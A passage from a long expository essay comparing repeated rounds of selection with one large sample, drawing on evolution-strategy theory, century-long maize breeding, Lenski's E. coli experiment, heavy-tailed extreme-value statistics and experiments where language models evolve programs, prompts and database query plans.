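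These methods work, but they often choose the wrong step size. *Mutation Strength Adaptation of the (μ/μ_I, λ)-ES for Large Population Sizes* (Omeradzic and Beyer, 2024) tested four versions on a sphere function with 100 variables, making 200 candidates per round and averaging the best 100. After a short initial phase, each version settled at a constant normalised step and made steady relative progress. For three of the four, this step was near the largest that still allowed progress and well above the best value. The normalised gain ranged from 0.7 for the slowest version to 3.5 for the fastest.

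Noise is a much bigger problem near an optimum than on an endless slope. On the sphere, it reduces the first term of the normalised gain but not the second, so the harm from random changes can outweigh what is left of the first term. If the panel's errors have a fixed spread σ_ε, setting the gain to zero shows that no step size can bring the expected shortfall below Nσ_ε/(4c_k). With 100 quantities, ten draws per round and an error spread of one point, this limit is 16 points. Averaging four tastings of every recipe halves the error spread and therefore the limit.

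Rechenberg proposed a remedy that takes less work, which Arnold also analyses. The cook has the panel taste biscuits with each change exaggerated, perhaps to four times its normal size, and then applies the winning change at normal size. Exaggeration makes all the biscuits worse by about the same amount, so the panel can still tell which direction is best. The differences between the biscuits are four times as large, so the panel's errors matter less.

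### How selection uses up variation

The cook can always make new random changes, but a breeder mostly selects among existing genetic differences, which selection tends to remove. Suppose 100 genes affect a trait, each plant has two copies of every gene, and half the copies of each gene in the population are the better version. Plants then have 100 better copies on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. A perfect plant would have 200, which is 14 standard deviations above the average, and only about one random plant in 10^60 would have that many.

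*Recombination* makes such a plant reachable. Each offspring receives a random half of each parent's copies, so good copies from different families can come together in one plant. However, plants differ less as the better copies become common, and the response to selection stops once every copy is the better kind.

The limit is further away when the better copies start out rare. If only 20% of the copies are better, the average plant has 40 of them, and the perfect plant is 28 spreads above that average. The variation also increases at first, because it is greatest when the two kinds are equally common.

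When a trait depends on very many genes of tiny effect, selection barely changes the frequency of any one of them. This is the idea behind the *infinitesimal model*, which breeders use to predict responses over several generations. Variation can still fall in two ways. According to Hill, selection makes families more alike by an amount that depends on its strength and accuracy, which is called the Bulmer effect. Inbreeding also gradually removes the variation within families.

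Inbreeding removes a fraction 1/(2N_e) of the remaining variation in each generation, where N_e is the *effective population size*, the size of an idealised population that would lose variation at the same rate. If the gains shrink in proportion to the variation, they form a geometric series that sums to 2N_e times the first gain, which Hill gives as the expected limit on the total gain from the original variation.

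This is a serious obstacle for iterated embryo selection within a single family. With only two founders, N_e is about 2, so the total gain would be roughly four times the first round's gain. With the 4.3% score, that is 14 IQ points rather than the 34 in the table. Ten rounds of steady gains would need many unrelated donors, and the final embryos would be only distantly related to any one of them.

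*Mutation* supplies new variation. Hill reports that across many traits and species, it adds about 0.1% to heritability per generation, which is very little over ten generations but a lot over 100. In a population of constant size, the variation lost to inbreeding eventually balances the variation gained from mutation, and selection could then in principle continue at a steady rate.

### A century of selection in maize

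The longest-running test of these ideas began in 1896, when C. G. Hopkins at the University of Illinois started selecting maize for the oil and protein in its kernels. *From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) describes the design. Hopkins divided one variety, Burr's White, into four lines: high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein. Each year, the breeders analysed individual ears and planted seed from the most extreme fifth, most recently 12 ears out of 60. They brought in no plants from outside.

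In the high-oil line, oil content rose from 4.7% to 22.4% in about 100 generations. Protein in the high-protein line rose from about 11% to 27% in replicated field trials, while *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection* gives 32%. After 61 generations, the gap between the high and low oil lines was 34 times the original spread. The averages of the selected lines were beyond those of any unselected maize, and nobody could have found such plants by testing more ears of Burr's White.

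The response in the high-oil line was nearly linear. Dudley reports a gain of 0.22 percentage points of oil per generation over the first nine generations, with a standard error of 0.07, and 0.16 points per generation from generation 59 to 100. Heritability, estimated from the response, fell much more, from 0.50 to 0.08. By the breeder's equation, the gain can stay this steady only if the selected ears exceed the average by much more than they used to, and the spread among ears in the high lines had indeed grown by generation 28.

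The two low lines made no further progress after generation 76. The simplest explanation is that they reached the bottom of the scale. Oil can't fall below zero, and Hill suggests that the low-protein line has reached the minimum at which seeds can survive. The cook's 100-point maximum stops a search in the same way, however much variation is left.

The breeders tested whether variation had run out. After 48 generations, they began selecting part of each line in the opposite direction. If selection had removed all the useful differences, these reversed lines could not have responded. All four responded, although the reversed low-oil line was slow to start. Genetic variation in the high lines also did not decline significantly between generations 69 and 98.

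This persistence is surprising for such a small population. By generation 70, the estimated inbreeding in every line was above 0.8, which corresponds to an N_e below about 22. The original variation should have produced at most 44 times the early response, or about 9.7 percentage points of oil. The actual gain was 17.7 points. The calculation is rough because the early response is uncertain and the breeding methods changed over time, but raising the early response by one standard error only raises the limit to 12.8 points.

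Dudley considers four explanations for the long response:

- **Many genes with rare favourable variants.** Dudley's estimates after 90 generations were 69 genes for oil, with the better variant initially at a frequency of 22%.
- **Interactions between genes.** A variant with no effect in the original plants may become useful once other genes have changed, which would keep releasing new variation.
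- **A changed environment.** When the growers began adding nitrogen fertiliser in generation 53, the gain per generation in the high-protein line rose from 0.14 to 0.26 percentage points.
- **New mutations.**

The first explanation has strong support, but the estimated number of genes is not independent evidence for it. The estimate uses the difference between the high and low lines, so it had to rise as they moved apart. It rose from 54 genes after 76 generations to 69 after 90. Genetic mapping gives better evidence. According to *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*, one analysis found at least 50 regions of the genome that contributed to the difference in oil, each accounting for at most 2% of it.

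Researchers disagree about how much interactions between genes matter. Dudley considers them important because several crosses between high and low lines had less oil or protein than the average of their parents, which wouldn't happen if gene effects simply added up. Hill thinks they had little influence on the response to selection, and points out that the mapped regions acted almost additively. Hill also cites an analysis by the geneticist Bruce Walsh, who attributes most of the response to variation in the founding plants but concludes that later mutations must have contributed.

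Maize therefore breaks the second premise, because the selected ears passed on only a fraction of their advantage. In the high lines, it comes close to satisfying the third. Other long experiments suggest that maize isn't unusual in this. *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection* reports that flour beetles selected for pupa weight over 130 generations kept getting heavier with only a small loss of genetic variation, and gives new mutations as the best explanation. Hill reports that commercial broiler chickens weighed almost five times as much at eight weeks in 2001 as a line kept unselected since 1957. The breeders' gains showed no sign of slowing between 1991 and 2001.

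### Slowing gains in bacteria

The microbiologist Richard Lenski's long-term experiment with the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* shows a different pattern. It follows 12 populations that started from the same ancestor. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) describes the procedure. Every day, the researchers move 1% of each culture into fresh medium, where the bacteria grow a hundredfold, over about 6.6 generations, until the glucose runs out. The bacteria that multiply fastest make up most of the next day's culture without anyone selecting them. The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations so they can later revive old bacteria and make them compete with their descendants.

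The score in these competitions is relative fitness, the growth rate of the evolved bacteria divided by that of their competitor. An earlier analysis had fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations, where t is the number of generations and w is fitness relative to the ancestor:

- a hyperbola, w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4,431), which can never exceed 1.70;
- a power law, w = (1 + 0.00515t)^0.095, which keeps rising but ever more slowly.

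Under the power law, fitness rises by 46% of the ancestor's level in the first 10,000 generations, but by only 3% of that level between generations 50,000 and 60,000. Late in the experiment, raising fitness by another 24% requires multiplying the total number of generations by about ten. The rate of gain is almost inversely proportional to time, much as improvements became rarer in the *Frontier-Eng* program searches.

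Lenski and colleagues then tested both curves on data not used to fit them, from more than 1,100 competitions with bacteria from nine of the populations. The hyperbola predicted a gain of 1.3% between generations 40,000 and 60,000, and the power law predicted 3.9%. The actual gain was 5.1%. This is strong evidence against the hyperbola's ceiling, and if anything the power law's prediction was too low. The result can't show that fitness will rise forever, and Lenski and colleagues concede that the gains may only continue "for a long time".

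The sphere model doesn't fit well either. It also has a maximum score, and a search with well-adjusted steps closes a fixed share of the remaining gap to that maximum each round. The bacteria slowed down much earlier than such a search would, but then kept improving for much longer.

Diminishing returns and clonal interference can together produce a power law. Under diminishing returns, the same helpful mutation gives a smaller advantage to bacteria that are already fitter. Clonal interference happens because these bacteria don't recombine. When two helpful mutations arise in different cells, the cells' descendants compete and one of the mutations is usually lost, whereas in maize a cross could have combined them. Several populations evolved much higher mutation rates early on, and these populations improved faster, as the model predicted.

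The third premise therefore does not hold for the bacteria, even though mutation keeps supplying new variation. The benefit from each useful mutation shrinks, so Lengler and Ravi's assumption of translation invariance also fails here.

The exact shape of the curve depends on how researchers measure fitness. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, show that switching from fitness per generation, which Lenski's group uses, to fitness per growth cycle can change even the ranking of mutants. The slowdown is equally clear in the logarithm of fitness, so it is too large to be just an effect of scale. This fitness measures success in direct competition, and other traits need not improve with it. *The stagnation paradox* points out that the evolved populations produced fewer, though larger, cells than their ancestor when each grew alone.

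## How heavy tails change the comparison

The case for rounds also depends on its first premise, that the scores within a round follow a Gaussian curve. The best of 1,000 Gaussian draws is only 29% further above the mean than the best of 100, so a searcher who splits 1,000 draws into ten rounds of 100 loses little in each round. When extreme scores are more common, the best of 1,000 is further ahead of the best of 100, so the searcher loses more in each round by splitting the draws.

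Let m(k) be the expected best of k draws, measured from the mean of the distribution. In the line model, R rounds of B/R draws gain R × m(B/R) on average, and a single round of B draws gains m(B). The advantage of rounds at a fixed budget is therefore

A = R × m(B/R)/m(B).

If A is 5, repeated rounds gain five times as much as one large sample with the same number of draws. The formula doesn't need the standard deviation σ, which is infinite for a power law with α of 2 or less.

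### The advantage for different tails

Suppose the number of rounds R stays fixed and the budget B grows. For Gaussian scores, m(k) grows like √(2 ln k). Dividing B by R subtracts ln R from ln B, which matters less as B grows, so A tends to R. A also tends to R for exponential scores, where the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x) and m(k) is roughly ln k − 0.42.

For a power law, the score that a draw exceeds with probability 1/k satisfies x^(−α) = 1/k, so x = k^(1/α). If α is above 1, m(k) grows in proportion to k^(1/α), and dividing the budget by R divides each round's gain by R^(1/α). A therefore tends to R/R^(1/α), or

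R^(1 − 1/α).

With ten rounds and α = 2, this limit is √10, or about 3.2.

For 1,000 draws in ten rounds of 100, the exact expected maxima give:

- Gaussian: A = 10 × 2.51/3.24 ≈ 7.7.
- Exponential: A = 10 × 4.19/6.49 ≈ 6.5.
- Pareto with α = 2: A = 10 × 15.7/54.1 ≈ 2.9.

The Pareto distribution is a power law with a fixed minimum value. Here the minimum is 1, and the chance of exceeding any larger x is exactly x^(−α). When α = 2, the mean is 2, so after we subtract the mean, three in four changes do slight harm and a few help a great deal.

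The table extends the comparison to other distributions. A *lognormal* score is e raised to the power of a Gaussian, here a standard one.

| Distribution of changes | 10 rounds of 100 | 1,000 single draws, incumbent kept | 10 rounds of 100,000 | Limit for ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 9.8 | 250 | 10.0 | 10 |
| Gaussian | 7.7 | 123 | 9.0 | 10 |
| Exponential | 6.5 | 57 | 8.3 | 10 |
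| Lognormal | 4.6 | 25 | 6.2 | 10 |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 4.0 | 18 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 2.9 | 9 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Repeated rounds do better than one large sample in every row. With 1,000 draws, the best plan is 250 times as good as one large sample in the first row, but only about four times as good in the last.

Yano and colleagues use a classical theorem that the best of a large sample, suitably rescaled, can follow only three types of curve. Scores with an upper bound, such as uniform ones, lead to a Weibull curve, scores with light tails to the Gumbel curve, and scores with power-law tails to a Fréchet curve. The limits depend on which of these families the distribution belongs to, and only the Fréchet family has a limit below R.

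For the lognormal, A approaches its limit so slowly that the limit can matter little in practice. The lognormal belongs to the Gumbel family, so A tends to 10, but the best of k draws grows roughly like e^√(2 ln k). Splitting the budget therefore multiplies each round's gain by about e^(−ln R/√(2 ln B)), which approaches 1 as B grows. A is 4.6 at a budget of 1,000, the same as the limit for a power law with α = 3. It reaches about 7.2 with a trillion draws and reaches 9 only with more than 10^100.

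Heavy tails also greatly reduce the number of draws a single large sample needs to match many rounds. To match ten rounds of best-of-ten, a single sample needs 6 × 10^52 draws with Gaussian changes, about 360 million with exponential changes, about 5,000 with lognormal changes, and about 480 with Pareto changes at α = 2.

### One large jump

In the line model, the best of all B changes always wins its own round. A search in rounds therefore gains what a single round would have gained from the same random changes, plus the gains from the winners of the other rounds. So A is also the expected total gain divided by the expected gain of the best round. If every round gained the same amount, the best of ten rounds would supply 10% of the total. It supplies 13% with Gaussian changes, 34% with Pareto changes at α = 2, and 48% at α = 1.5.

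The reason is easiest to see with two draws whose sum is very large. Either one draw was huge or both were fairly large, and the tail determines which is more likely:

- **Power law with α = 2, sum of at least 100.** The chance that one of the two draws exceeds 100 is about 1 in 5,000. The chance that both exceed 50 is about 1 in 6 million.
- **Gaussian, sum of at least 6σ.** The chance that one of the two draws exceeds 6σ is about 1 in 500 million. The chance that both exceed 3σ is about 1 in 550,000.

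With a power law, an exceptional sum almost always comes from one exceptional draw. This is the *principle of a single big jump*, which a paper of the same name describes as folklore and applies to the highest point of a random walk. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) illustrates it with two draws from the same distribution. As their sum grows without limit, one draw's share of it tends to 0 or 1 if the tails are heavy, and to one half if they are light. For repeated selection, this means that an extraordinary total usually comes from one extraordinary round. According to *Probabilities of large values for sums of i.i.d. non-negative random variables* (2021), the remaining draws behave like an ordinary sample, so the other rounds of such a run would look typical.

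*The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018) extends the principle from power laws to the *subexponential* distributions, which include tails like exp(−x^a) with a below 1. The lognormal is also subexponential, although its A tends to R. The exact definition is unsettled, and *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) finds that one draw can dominate even for distributions that mathematicians don't usually call heavy-tailed.

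The linear law still holds for a power law with α above 1. Every round has the same finite expected gain m(k), so the expected total is still R × m(k). The heavy tail changes how well that average describes a single run. *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples* (Nguyen, 2018) summarizes earlier theorems on this. One shows that the largest term's share of a sum shrinks to zero if and only if the mean is finite, so with enough rounds, no single round dominates. Another shows that for α between 1 and 2, the gap between a sum and its expected value stays about as large as the largest term, however many terms there are.

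As a result, the total becomes predictable only slowly as rounds are added. Halving the typical variation relative to the total takes four times as many rounds with Gaussian changes, eight times as many with α = 1.5, and 64 times as many with α = 1.2.

The same luck affects a single large sample. For the best of 1,000 draws, the middle 80% of outcomes run from 2.8σ to 3.7σ above the mean if the draws are Gaussian, and from 19 to 95 above it if they are Pareto with α = 2. In about one run in eleven, a single change gains more than 100, compared with an expected total of 157 for all ten rounds. A searcher who compared the two plans by trying each once could easily pick the wrong one.

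Heavy tails also remove the earlier limit of σ√(2D) on what selection can gain for a divergence of D nats. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a tail is heavier than every exponential, some distribution has an average score as high as you like while diverging as little as you like from the original. The construction raises the probability of scores above some high value t to c/t, which adds about c to the average. For a power law, the resulting divergence is roughly proportional to (ln t)/t, which approaches zero as t grows.

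### When the mean is infinite

For α of 1 or less, the expected best of any number of draws is infinite, so A is undefined, but we can still compare the typical sizes of the two gains. The best of B draws is typically around B^(1/α), and the winner of each small round is typically around (B/R)^(1/α). For α below 1, the sum of R such winners is around R^(1/α) times as large as one winner. The factors of R cancel, so the sum over rounds and the best of all B draws have the same order of magnitude.

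How much the other rounds add follows from the power law:

1. Take the best round's gain as 1, and consider how many other rounds gain more than a fraction t of it.
2. With many rounds, this number averages t^(−α) − 1. For α = ½, for instance, one other round on average gains more than a quarter as much as the best.
3. Adding up these averages over every t between 0 and 1 gives the total gain of the other rounds, which is α/(1 − α).
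4. Including the best round, the total averages 1/(1 − α) times the best round's gain.

Nguyen credits this limit to Bingham and Teugels. For α = ½, the total gain over an unlimited number of rounds is on average only twice the single best change among the same draws. For α = 0.9, the ratio is 10. At α = 1, the ratio grows without limit, but only about as fast as ln R.

### Many survivors with power-law jumps

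The gain per round from keeping N survivors also approaches a fixed ceiling as N grows when changes have a light tail, but has no ceiling when they have a power-law tail. If every candidate survives and has two offspring, the population doubles each round, and the best of the 2^n jumps in round n is typically around 2^(n/α). The leader's score then grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

Bérard and Maillard (2018), in *The limiting process of N-particle branching random walk with polynomial tails*, work out what happens when only the best N survive. The process is the same as Bérard and Gouéré's, with two offspring per survivor, except that jumps are never negative. Bérard and Maillard describe the population in terms of tribes:

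1. At a typical time, nearly all the survivors belong to one big tribe near the back.
2. Occasionally, one candidate makes a huge jump and lands far ahead.
3. Its descendants are so far ahead that selection removes almost none of them, and their number doubles every round.
4. After about log₂ N rounds they fill nearly all N places, and the old tribe dies out.

The time scale is therefore log₂ N rounds, or about ten for a thousand survivors. During that time the population makes 2N log₂ N jumps, and the largest is typically around (2N log₂ N)^(1/α). For α above 1, Bérard and Maillard prove that the long-run gain per round is, for large N, a constant times

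(2N log₂ N)^(1/α)/log₂ N.

With α = 2, increasing the number of survivors from a thousand to a million multiplies the gain per round by about 22. With Gaussian jumps, the leading formula gives a rise of less than 10% for the same increase in survivors.

For α below 1, the score grows faster than linearly with the number of rounds. After n rounds it is of order n^(1/α), so doubling the rounds quadruples the score when α = ½.

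The formula also shows how much keeping so many survivors slows progress. A population gets roughly one useful jump per log₂ N rounds, because each new leader's descendants need that long to take over. A cook who kept only the best recipe could build on the best jump of every round. The constant in Bérard and Maillard's formula can't exceed the expected largest jump in one such period, measured in units of (2N log₂ N)^(1/α). With the same 2N draws per round, keeping one survivor therefore gains at least (log₂ N)^(1 − 1/α) times as much as keeping N, to leading order. For a thousand survivors and α = 2, that factor is about 3.2. TheMathematical expression for the factor is the limit of A with log₂ N in place of R.

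*Genealogy and spatial distribution of the N-particle branching random walk* (Penington, Roberts and Talyigás, 2021) proves two parts of the tribe picture that Bérard and Maillard had only predicted. One is that almost all the survivors are close to the last one, relative to the size of the big jumps. The leader is typically a big jump ahead of them.

A few survivors picked at random almost certainly descend from a single candidate that lived between log₂ N and 2 log₂ N rounds earlier, where N is the number of survivors. For a thousand survivors, that is 10 to 20 rounds. The descendants of a candidate that jumped ahead more recently haven't had time to fill the population. The sampled family lines separate soon after the common ancestor and stay separate, so the family tree looks like a star.

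In the light-tailed case, physicists expect common ancestors to be far older, about 330 rounds back for a thousand survivors, and family lines to merge in several steps instead of almost all at once. Mathematicians have proved this for a related continuous-time model but, according to Penington and colleagues, not for the process with exactly N survivors.

Some distributions fall between these cases. In *N-Branching random walk with α-stable spine*, Mallein (2018) analyses jumps whose tail is an exponential multiplied by a power of the distance. The gain per round still has a ceiling, but for some of these jumps the gap between the gain and the ceiling shrinks more slowly than 1/(ln N)². In 2021, Penington and colleagues listed the case of tails like exp(−x^a), with a below 1, as an open problem.

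### When the errors have the heavy tail

The large jumps discussed so far have been real improvements. If the panel's errors follow a power law but the real differences between recipes don't, the comparison changes in the opposite direction. Gui and colleagues showed that the winner of a very large round is then little better than a random pick, and Kwa and colleagues proved a similar result for accepting any candidate above a rising threshold.

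Gui and colleagues also calculate that the winner's real advantage over a random candidate shrinks in proportion to 1/k^(1/α) as k grows. In a large round, the winning score is typically around k^(1/α). An error that large is nearly as likely for a mediocre recipe as for a good one, so the score is weak evidence of quality.

With these gains in place of m(k), and fresh scores in every round, the advantage of repeated rounds over a single round becomes R^(1 + 1/α), which is more than R. For ten rounds and α = 2, it is about 32. Smaller rounds help in two ways, since there are more of them and selection is better in each. But the formula applies only when even the small rounds are large enough for errors to dominate, and then neither plan gains much. A searcher would do better with rounds near the size where the real gain peaks.

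### Evidence from enzymes and language models

One of the clearest examples of a heavy tail comes from antibiotic resistance. Schenk, Szendro and colleagues (2012, *Quantifying the Adaptive Potential of an Antibiotic Resistance Enzyme*) made random mutations in a bacterial enzyme and found 48 that increased resistance to the antibiotic cefotaxime. They measured resistance as the concentration at which only one cell in 10,000 survives. The original enzyme reached 0.052 micrograms per millilitre, and the mutants ranged from 0.055 to 1.41.

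The estimated tail index was between about 1 and 2. If the estimate held for all changes, the limit of A for ten rounds would be at most 3.2. The estimate was roughly constant whether the researchers used all 48 mutants or only the best 20, as it should be for a real power law. It became unstable with fewer than 20. One mutant was much more resistant than the others, and without it the tail looked lighter, but still heavy.

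This result may not be typical. Schenk and colleagues note that most earlier studies of well-adapted organisms had found exponential tails, and they knew of no earlier example of a power law. Cefotaxime was also a new challenge for the enzyme, which had very little activity against it. Large improvements may be more common when the starting point is poor.

Scores from reward models mostly look light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues had a language model write 16,000 short texts and found that a reward model's scores for them were approximately Gaussian. Scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to interpret and might follow a power law with α near 5. In case random sampling had missed a heavy tail, they also used an optimiser to search for inputs with unusually high scores, but the best it found scored only about two points above the average.

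Yano and colleagues compared the upper and lower tails of scores from six reward models on three sets of answers, separately for correct and incorrect answers. The upper tail was shorter in 26 of the 36 cases. This gives no sign of a power law at the far end, but doesn't rule one out.

Programs can behave differently. In *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature*, Li (2026) had a language model write rules for choosing the next city on a delivery route. The starting rule, which always chose the nearest unvisited city, scored 1. One method wrote 300 new versions of the starting rule and kept the best. The other changed one rule at a time for 150 steps, rescoring the old rule and scoring the new one at each step, so both methods used the same number of evaluations.

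| Routes per evaluation | Best of 300 versions | One change at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.010 | 0.938 |
| 4 | 1.022 | 0.992 |
| 16 | 1.031 | 1.012 |
| 64 | 1.043 | 1.068 |

Li attributes the single sample's lead in the first three rows to two causes. The new versions of the starting rule had a heavy upper tail, and changes made rules worse on average, with a mean score of 0.85 after many unselected changes. The experiment can't separate the two. Noise also mattered, because an unlucky comparison could lead the search to replace a good rule with a worse one. The order reversed when each evaluation used 64 routes. On a second task, packing items into bins, changing one program at a time did better at every noise level when the model received a neutral instruction to improve the program or write an alternative.

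### What a sample can show

The *Hill estimator* is the standard way to estimate α. It takes the highest scores in a sample and averages the logarithms of their ratios to a cut-off just below them. For a power law this average is 1/α, whatever the cut-off. With 20 scores above the cut-off, the standard error is about 22%. A lower cut-off includes more scores, which reduces the random error, but some of those scores may not follow the power law.

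Even a precise estimate describes only the part of the tail in the sample. Around the top 10% of a lognormal distribution, the tail falls as steeply as a power law with α = 1.8. The equivalent α rises to 2.7 around the top 1%, 3.4 around the top 0.1% and 5.0 around the top millionth. A few hundred lognormal scores can therefore look like a power law, and a searcher extrapolating from them would expect much larger jumps than a bigger sample would produce.

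Comparing repeated rounds with one large sample doesn't require knowing the ultimate shape of the tail, because A depends only on m(B/R) and m(B). A trial sample of 1,000 scores contains ten separate groups of 100, whose winners give a rough estimate of m(100). It contains only one group of 1,000, so m(1,000) is harder to estimate, especially with heavy tails. The estimates also apply only to changes from the starting point, and changes to later winners may have a different distribution.

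### Scores with a maximum

A score with a maximum cannot follow a power law at arbitrarily high values. Kwa and colleagues point out that every reward model with a limit on input length has a maximum score, because it can receive only finitely many inputs. They call such scores effectively heavy-tailed if the scores reach large enough values and a power law or similar tail fits them well within their range.

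A maximum score can greatly reduce the effect of the tail. Suppose the cook's recipe scores 50, changes in points follow the Pareto distribution with α = 2, and scores are capped at 100. One round of 1,000 then gains 36 points on average and has a 31% chance of reaching the cap. Ten rounds of 100 almost always reach it, for a gain of 50, so A falls from 2.9 without the cap to 1.4 with it. For Gaussian changes with a spread of 10 points, A falls from 7.7 to about 1.5. When the budget is large enough to come near the cap with either one round or repeated rounds, the shape of the tail has little effect on the comparison.

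"Heavy tail" can mean something different for bounded scores. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and applies the Hill estimator to the gap below 1, where a heavy tail means that many answers are close to the maximum. Best-of-k then gets close to the maximum after a few draws, whereas with a power law, larger samples keep finding much higher scores.

The antibiotic experiment shows how a cap can hide a heavy tail. Schenk and colleagues also converted resistance into an estimate of reproductive success, which is capped because a bacterium produces at most two cells each time it divides. At the lowest dose, the distribution of this estimate across the same 48 mutants appeared to have a truncated tail, although the data couldn't rule out an exponential one. At higher doses, the tail was heavy again.

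Resistance has no such cap, but the number of possible mutations is finite. The gene has 2,583 possible single-letter changes, and the researchers estimated that they had found every beneficial mutation in the two most resistant groups. A larger sample of single mutations would therefore be unlikely to beat their best mutant. Other experiments with repeated rounds of mutation and selection have produced highly resistant enzymes that combine several mutations.

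## Experiments with language-model search

A language model can follow either of the cook's plans, writing computer programs instead of recipes. In *independent sampling*, which is best-of-k, the model reads a description of the task and writes many programs, each from scratch, and the searcher keeps the best one. In *program evolution*, which is re-centring, the model reads the best program so far and writes an edited version, so later edits build on any improvement. In both methods, an evaluator, which is ordinary code, runs each program and scores it.

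In the line model, 200 single edits would gain 29 times as much as the best of 200 fresh programs. The experiments below all find a much smaller advantage for evolution, ranging from clear to almost none.

The names for methods in this literature are confusing. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) samples every program from the task description alone. In the repeated sampling of Beck and colleagues, the model edits the original program every time. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses "Sequential Best-of-N" for editing the best program so far, which is re-centring. *Don't gamble, GAMBLe* (Ellis and Castro, 2026) uses "Best-of-N" for a greedy search that shows the model earlier programs.

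A language model's edits also differ from the cook's random changes because they depend on the prompt. Ellis and Castro prove that when the prompt includes earlier programs, the best score so far is generally not enough to predict the next gain. Two runs with the same best score can have different chances of improving because they reached it with different programs. The third premise of the linear law is that every winner's successors scatter in the same way.

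In the experiments, search failed badly on two tasks. On the first, packing small shapes into a rectangle, runs with GPT-OSS-20B ended near a score of 44 under all three search methods, while another system reached 82. On the second, more than 120,000 programs all scored zero because the evaluator gave no credit for partial solutions. The spread σ was therefore zero, so selection could not distinguish better programs from worse ones.

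### Where edits accumulate

The most direct test changes only which version the model edits. In *Lineage Is Memory*, Yang and Shi (2026) had a model improve either a short program or a prompt for another model, starting every edit from either the original version or the best version so far. Each run allowed up to seven edits to a prompt or 11 to a program. Editing the best version raised accuracy on unseen test cases by an average of 23.8 percentage points over seven tasks. With a second model, the gain was 22.2 points over five tasks.

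One extra task shows that such gains come from seeing new mistakes as old ones are fixed. The model had to sort bank customers' questions into 12 categories, whose names appeared only in the feedback, which listed four wrong answers at a time. When every edit started from the original prompt, the model saw the same four each round, learned four names and got 32% of the test questions right, close to four in 12. When edits built on one another, solved cases dropped off the list, so new names appeared and accuracy reached 86%. Both searches needed an explicit instruction to copy facts from the feedback into the prompt. Without it, the search that built on earlier edits scored only 37%.

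This supports the second and third premises while there are names left to learn. Each new version keeps what earlier ones learned, and each new name adds about the same amount. But Yang and Shi acknowledge that they built most of their tasks in a way that favours accumulating rules, so the results don't show how common such tasks are.

Beck and colleagues tested Hill Sampling on three mathematical problems. In this method, an edit replaces the current candidate if it scores at least as high. Each method had three runs per problem, with the same number of model outputs.

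- **Circle packing** asks for 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square with the largest possible sum of radii. With 12,800 outputs per run, only versions of Hill Sampling reached the top scores. A separate run with a longer time limit set a published record of 2.635983 after 14 rounds of 512 edits.
- **Sums and differences of sets** asks for a set of whole numbers with many distinct differences but few distinct sums. With 38,400 outputs per run, there was no significant difference between the methods, and each had a run with the same top score.
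- **Erdős's minimum-overlap problem** asks for a function that overlaps as little as possible with shifted copies of its complement. With 5,120 outputs per run, Hill Sampling did best. Repeated sampling had a high average, but none of its runs matched Hill Sampling's best.

The failure on sets probably comes from the starting program. It searched whole numbers below 250, while the best known sets are sparse and may contain numbers in the millions. Edits rarely changed this approach, so later rounds had little to build on. In another run, Beck and colleagues switched models, removed the starting program and added a hint about sparse sets. The result rose from 96% to 99% of the score of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-evolution system.

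The comparison of round sizes is also hard to reconcile with the line model. With the same total number of edits, rounds of 64 should gain about six times as much as rounds of 512. But the best results on Erdős's problem came from rounds of 512, even though that search had only ten rounds. This would make sense if helpful edits are rare, since a large round then discards few of them. Beck and colleagues also tried keeping several good programs, adding random or unusual older ones, and showing the model several at once. None of these changes had a significant advantage over keeping one program, and the line model would predict this lack of advantage.

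Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, ran a similar comparison on AI research. The task was to improve the code that trains nanoGPT, a small language model, to minimize the model's prediction error after 25 minutes of training. GPT-5 proposed ideas in rounds of 80, and an automated system implemented and tested them. After one round, the search was about level with best-of-80, as expected. It clearly beat best-of-160 after two rounds and best-of-240 after three.

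In the line model, three rounds of 80 gain 2.6 times as much as one round of 240. But the nanoGPT search did more than re-centre on each round's winner. The language model read many earlier ideas that had beaten the baseline and tried to combine their strengths. For part of each batch, it had to propose ideas unlike any earlier ones. The experiment therefore shows that learning from earlier results helps, but not how much of the gain comes from building on the winner.

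The gains also shrank over longer searches. Only Claude 4.5 Opus kept improving, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet levelled off early. Opus's best idea cut the time needed to reach a target error from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the human record was 2.1 minutes. The models seem to have run out of useful ideas while large improvements were still possible, so the third premise failed within about ten rounds.

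The closest match to the cook's second plan is an experiment on databases. A database engine turns each query into a plan, which is a sequence of steps for finding and combining the data. *Making Databases Faster with LLM Evolutionary Sampling* (Erol, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to edit these plans so that they ran faster. One search made five edits per round for four rounds, each time starting from the best plan so far. The other made 20 edits to the original plan and kept the best. GPT-5 also wrote the test queries, 120 for each of two standard benchmark databases, TPC-H and TPC-DS.

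| Speedup over the original plan | Best of 20 | Four rounds of five |
|---|---|---|
| TPC-H, median query | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| TPC-H, 90th percentile | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| TPC-H, largest | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| TPC-DS, median query | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| TPC-DS, 90th percentile | 1.13 | 1.12 |
| TPC-DS, largest | 3.02 | 4.37 |

In the line model, four rounds of five gain 2.5 times as much as the best of 20. On TPC-H, the median gain from four rounds was only 1.2 times the gain from a single round (12% against 10%), and on TPC-DS it was smaller than the gain from a single round. Erol and colleagues also found that the fourth round added little. Most plans probably have only a few useful changes, such as combining the smallest tables first, so more rounds add nothing once the search has found them.

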